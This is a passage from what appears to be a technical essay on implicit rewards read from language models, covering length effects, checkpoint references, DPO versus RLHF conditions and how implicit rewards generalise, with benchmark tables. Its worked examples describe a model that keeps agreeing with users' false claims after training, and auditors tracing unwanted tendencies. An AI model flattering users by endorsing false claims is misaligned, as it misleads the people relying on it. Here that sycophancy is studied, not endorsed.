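| Generative verifier | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 66.4 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 85.4 | 37.7 | 63.8 |

It is impressive that a reward with no preference training keeps up with the trained models at all. But it leads Skywork by only a tenth of a point, scores below both trained models in maths and code, and does no better than chance on hard pairs.

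They also used the reward for reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward computed from its own frozen logits, and its average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, with gains ranging from 1.4 points on AIME 2024 to 10.7 on Minerva. They prove that such training can reduce how much errors compound over a long response, and that a second round would add nothing because the new policy is already optimal for its own reward. Their theory has no entropy bonus at this stage, so the optimal policy always gives the most probable response. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving likely answers more consistently rather than from better mathematics. The one example they print is consistent with this, since the original model's response turns into Python code and nonsense, while the trained model gives a short, clear solution.

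Another experiment bears on whether a model has a single reward. The same model received different instructions for judging responses in four fields, including academic writing and entertainment. It picked the preferred academic response 76.9% of the time with the academic instructions and 30.4% of the time with the entertainment instructions. The instructions are part of the state, so changing them changes the policy and hence the reward.

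### Why length matters so much

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a uniform reference a log-probability of −log 50,000 ≈ −10.8 for every token. Earlier, two versions of the absolute reward, β log π and β log(nπ), came apart when the agent could choose when to stop. With language models the gap between them is enormous. Suppose a model gives its tokens an average log-probability of −2, and β = 1:

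| Response | log π | Log-ratio to a uniform choice of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −200 | +882 |
| 300 tokens | −600 | +2,646 |

The first version scores the short response higher and the second scores the long one higher, both by margins far larger than any difference in quality. Log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token lowers the total reward under the first version. Under the second, each extra token raises the total unless the token's probability is below one in 50,000.

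Li, Xu and colleagues avoid the extra 10.8 per token by treating all responses as H tokens long, with padding after the end. If the uniform reference also covers the padding, it gives every response the same probability, so only log π remains. This score favors short responses, and their experiments limit that preference by weighting early tokens more heavily. On RM-Bench, each token counts for 7% less than the one before, down to a floor of 3% of the first token's weight after about 50 tokens. The V terms cancel only when all tokens have equal weight, so the weighted score depends partly on the overall level of the logits, which next-token training leaves undetermined.

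Using the starting model as the reference removes most of the length effect, because each added token lowers the log-probability under both models. Some of the effect remains because the log-ratio, averaged over the fine-tuned model's own responses, is a KL divergence, which never decreases as responses get longer. Gao and colleagues divide the log-ratio by the number of tokens when they score partial responses. The survey also describes DICE, which subtracts a length penalty from the implicit reward.

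### A checkpoint from halfway through training

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, study supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. They prove that, without discounting, this is a case of inverse soft Q-learning, so log π is again the reward plus value terms that cancel over a response. They then drop the value terms and subtract the log-probability from a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

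r(s, a) = log π_final(a|s) − log π_half(a|s).

They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 examples, then trained them further with reinforcement learning on this reward, using the same prompts. GPT-4o compared the resulting models with the fine-tuned ones on three sets of instructions. The table gives the lowest and highest win rates across the three sets. A win rate below 50% means that reinforcement learning made the model worse.

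| Model | Halfway checkpoint | log π with value terms | log π alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 61–63% | 59–60% | 46–50% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55–60% | 53–58% | 45–47% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 59–61% | 52–54% | 40–45% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 59–67% | 56–64% | 48–51% |

Li, Vu and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last column to the preference for short responses. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the middle column. In theory, adding the value terms changes a response's total reward only by a constant that depends only on the prompt, so the reward in the middle column should favour short responses just as much. The difference must come from how training handles noisy estimates, or from value terms that don't cancel at the end of a response.

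The choice of checkpoint also matters. An early checkpoint makes the rewards large and noisy, while a late one differs too little from the final model. Checkpoints near the middle gave the best results. Discounting made the results worse for all four models, although Li, Xu and colleagues used it. The checkpoint probably already offsets most of the length effect, so a discount only throws away information about later tokens.

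One example shows that the reward can locate an error at a single token. In the problem, a worker earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that for five hours of overtime. When the researchers changed the 1.2 in a correct solution to 2.2, the reward dropped at the wrong digit and barely changed elsewhere.

With this reference, anything the model learned in the first half of fine-tuning and kept unchanged in the second half scores zero. The reward measures the direction in which the model was still moving, and reinforcement learning pushes the model further in that direction. This works well if the second half of fine-tuning was still improving the model.

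### Combining several models

An observer might average the implicit rewards of several pairs of models, or combine several models into one reference. Either way, the result is still a log-ratio, but its reference depends on how the models are combined.

Averaging rewards with weights wᵢ gives Σ wᵢ log(πᵢ/μᵢ), the log-ratio of the weighted geometric mean of the πᵢ to that of the starting models μᵢ. The reference is therefore the weighted geometric mean of the starting models, rescaled to sum to one. This rescaling only changes the reward by a constant for each prompt. If all the models had the same starting model, that model remains the reference. Adding the rewards instead of averaging them has the same effect as raising β.

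If the observer instead picks one of the starting models at random for each response, the reference is their ordinary average. Suppose one starting model gives a response with probability 0.5, another with probability 0.005, and the fine-tuned model with probability 0.5. The ordinary average is about 0.25 and the geometric mean is 0.05, so the relative reward is 0.68β against the average and 2.3β against the geometric mean. A tendency that only some of the starting models have gets a larger relative reward when the reference is the geometric mean.

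Neither method brings the reference close to uniform over text. Choosing at random among k models adds at most log k to their average entropy per response. A hundred models add at most 4.6 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), less than half the 10.8 nats of a uniform choice of one token.

### Tendencies the starting model already had

A pretrained model fails the condition on every action by a wide margin. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a token that the model gives a probability of 0.9 is 45,000 times as likely as under a uniform distribution, and switching the reference from the model to the uniform distribution changes that token's reward by 10.7β. The relative reward of a fine-tuned model therefore can't be treated as an absolute reward, and is best read as a measure of what training changed.

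Suppose users make false claims and the starting model agrees with 90% of them. People prefer a correction 73% of the time, so the reward for correcting is 1 higher than the reward for agreeing. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of a correction by e, from 1:9 to about 2.7:9. The trained model corrects 23% of the claims and still agrees with 77%. Its implicit reward is 0.84 for correcting and −0.16 for agreeing. Someone who saw only these rewards would think the model usually corrects false claims. If training had left the agreement rate at 90%, both rewards would be zero.

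Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, give the condition for a bad tendency like this one to survive. The soft-optimal policy prefers the better response only if

log [μ(better)/μ(worse)] > −(reward lead)/β.

In the example, the left side is log(1/9) ≈ −2.2 and the right side is −1, so the condition fails. With β = 0.1, the right side would be −10, and the trained model would almost always correct the user. Yang and colleagues describe policies that improve on the reference by DPO's measure but still prefer the worse response. They argue that training can get stuck among these policies because its gradients weaken as the policy improves on the reference.

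Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives when the condition fails, which is a stronger claim than the algebra supports. The substitution behind DPO is valid whichever response the soft-optimal policy favours. Given enough preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, both methods arrive at the policy that corrects 23% of claims, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can also prefer the worse response. The condition is still a useful test of whether the starting model is good enough for the chosen β. Their method adds a constraint that pushes the policy to give the preferred response a higher probability than the other response.

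With a uniform reference over tokens, the reward would reflect the trained model's tendency to agree, but fluency would affect it much more. The trained model agrees 3.3 times as often as it corrects, which would give agreement a reward 1.2β higher than correction. Replacing a single word of probability 0.1 with one of probability 0.0001 would lower the reward by 6.9β.

It is better to apply the uniform reference to the choice between agreeing and correcting. The observer can sample a few hundred responses, sort them into agreements and corrections, and compare each share with 50%. This gives rewards of 0.43β for agreeing and −0.77β for correcting, with no contribution from grammar or length. The result depends on how the observer defines the categories, as it did when an observer counted a highway's lanes separately. Adding a third category for evasive answers would shift the zero point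 of the reward.

The entropy condition can also hold for such a choice even when it fails badly for text. If a starting model agreed with 52% of some kind of claim, its choice would be within about 4% of uniform. If fine-tuning raised that rate to 80%, the relative reward for agreeing would be 0.43β and the absolute reward 0.47β, so an observer could report either with little risk of misleading anyone.

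### How well implicit rewards generalise

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit rewards with explicit ones, which come from an extra output layer on top of the model's internal representation of the text. They trained both kinds on the same preferences, starting from the same six language models, and measured how often each ranked a new pair correctly:

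| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

They attribute the gap to the implicit rewards' dependence on exact wording. In a simpler experiment, models learned to prefer four sentences expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement. Both kinds of reward ranked these sentences perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit rewards were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had reversed the preference for other wordings. Raising a sentence's implicit reward requires making its exact tokens more probable, which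 may take probability away from other ways of saying the same thing.

The evidence went against two other explanations for the gap. Subtracting log μ isn't the cause, because the gap remained when the reference was removed. Nor is the cause that an implicit reward model has to learn to produce good responses as well as judge them. Razin and colleagues trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit rewards were 99.3% accurate on new networks, although the models never generated a correct cycle. This is possible because a relative reward only needs the probability of a correct answer to rise by a constant factor, even if it started at one in a trillion.

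*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied human preferences, also finds that implicit rewards score lower than explicit reward models. A Tulu-3 model trained with DPO averaged 55.4, compared with 70.0 for the best Skywork reward model listed beside it. But the two models were trained on different data, so this result is weaker evidence about the effect of the reward's form than Razin and colleagues' matched comparison.

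Gao and colleagues reply that the log-ratio is a good form for a reward and that the problem is how researchers train it. The usual methods fit only the total reward for a complete response. If a correct two-step solution should total 2, then step rewards of 2 and 0 fit as well as 0 and 2, much as potential shaping moves reward between steps without changing the total. People then use these step rewards to judge single steps, even though training never determined them. Gao and colleagues instead train the running total after every token to predict whether the final answer will be correct.

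With Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, this achieved an F1 score (which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms) of 39.1 for locating errors in mathematical reasoning, compared with 27.8 for a DPO reward and 25.4 for an earlier implicit method. Accuracy in choosing the best of several solutions rose only from 26.3% to 28.1%. So the reply succeeds for single steps, which the old training constrained least. It doesn't answer the finding about paraphrases, because a model can learn the right running total for one wording and still get another wrong.

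### Inferring a model's aims from a pair of models

The log-ratio between a model and its starting point gives a reward that automatically fits the model perfectly, so the fit is not evidence that the model pursues anything. It would be just as perfect for two models from unrelated projects with the same vocabulary. An auditor who wants to infer the model's aims from this reward first has to check that it predicts something new, such as how the model behaves on prompts not used to compute it.

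A reward read from a language model can change sign depending on which earlier model it is measured against. Suppose the pretrained model agreed with 50% of false claims, supervised fine-tuning raised this to 90%, and preference training lowered it to 77%. The final model's reward for agreeing is −0.16β relative to the model just before preference training, but +0.43β relative to the pretrained model. The first value covers only preference training and the second also covers fine-tuning, so an auditor who wants to know where a tendency came from needs both. Neither would reveal a tendency that the pretrained model already had.

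A response can have a large relative reward and still be rare. If fine-tuning raises its probability from one in a billion to one in a million, its relative reward is 6.9β, though users may never see it. Relative rewards can therefore help an auditor find traces of unwanted training, but the auditor has to think of the response to test, because sampling would take about a million attempts to produce it once. Because of the paraphrase problem, the auditor should also test several wordings of the response before drawing a conclusion about its meaning.
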